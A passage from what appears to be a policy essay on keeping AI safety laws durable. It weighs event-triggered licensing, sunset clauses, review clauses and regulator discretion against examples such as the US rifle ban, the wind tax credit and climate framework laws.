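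A single law containing all three steps could save time, because supporters would need to win only one vote. Fixed start dates are risky, though, because Colorado and the EU both retreated as theirs approached. The law could instead start licensing after a specific event, such as a government test finding that a model would substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Switzerland's carbon tax similarly rises when emissions fall too slowly. Opponents would have no date to campaign against, but they would dispute the test results, and a hostile government could avoid the trigger by not running the tests. To reduce that risk, the law could let any of several bodies run them, including a state regulator or an approved outside firm.

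### The case for rules that expire

Making a rule harder to repeal is only useful if the rule deserves to last, and with AI that is often unclear. A sunset clause ends a measure on a set date unless legislators renew it. Supporters can point to the EU's farm subsidies, which Jordan and Moore cite as a harmful policy that became locked in. Policies also drift, becoming less effective as the world changes. An AI rule written for models that answer questions may make little sense for thousands of agents working together.

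Mistakes in licensing would be the hardest to correct. Licensed companies benefit from keeping newcomers out, so they would defend a bad licensing system as firmly as a good one. American states have abolished very few occupational licences since the 1970s, although economists have long criticised many of them for raising prices without improving quality.

But under a sunset clause, supporters have to win to keep a measure, instead of opponents having to win to repeal it. In the survival calculation, suppose the measure expires every term, friendly governments always renew it and hostile ones never do. Its chance of lasting three terms is 0.5³, or 0.125, which is lower than the 0.17 for a permanent measure that hostile governments nearly always try to repeal.

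Sunset clauses are also more likely to end some measures than others. The US ban on many semi-automatic rifles expired in 2004 after ten years, and Congress has never renewed it, even when Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency. Most of the 2001 and 2003 tax cuts also had an expiry date, but Congress made most of them permanent in 2013. An AI rule looks more like the rifle ban, because people notice when their taxes are about to rise, while few notice when a safety rule may have prevented a disaster.

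Repeated expiry does damage even when the policy is renewed. The American tax credit for wind power lapsed at the end of 1999, 2001 and 2003. Congress restored it each time, but new installations fell by more than 70% in the year after each lapse. Peng's stop-start subsidies had the same problem. An audit firm wouldn't train many specialists if its market might disappear every two years.

A review clause requires officials to study a rule and propose changes by a set date. It keeps some of the benefits of a sunset, but the rule continues if nobody acts. Lawmakers can also fix the duty in a statute and leave the details to a regulator. The statute might require developers of the most capable models to test them for specified dangers, while the regulator decides which models count and which tests are good enough. If a compute threshold stopped catching dangerous models, the regulator could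 then replace it without another vote in Congress.

A hostile government could use the same flexibility to make the rule ineffective. Campos and colleagues describe research on climate framework laws in Germany, Ireland and New Zealand, which found that adjustable designs also create opportunities for backsliding. American fuel economy law is particularly vulnerable because it lets regulators loosen a standard more quickly than they can tighten one. An AI statute could do the opposite by letting the regulator tighten a test quickly when new evidence appears, and requiring a year's notice and published evidence before any loosening. A hostile president could still weaken the rule, but doing so would take up part of a four-year term and give opponents a document to challenge in court.
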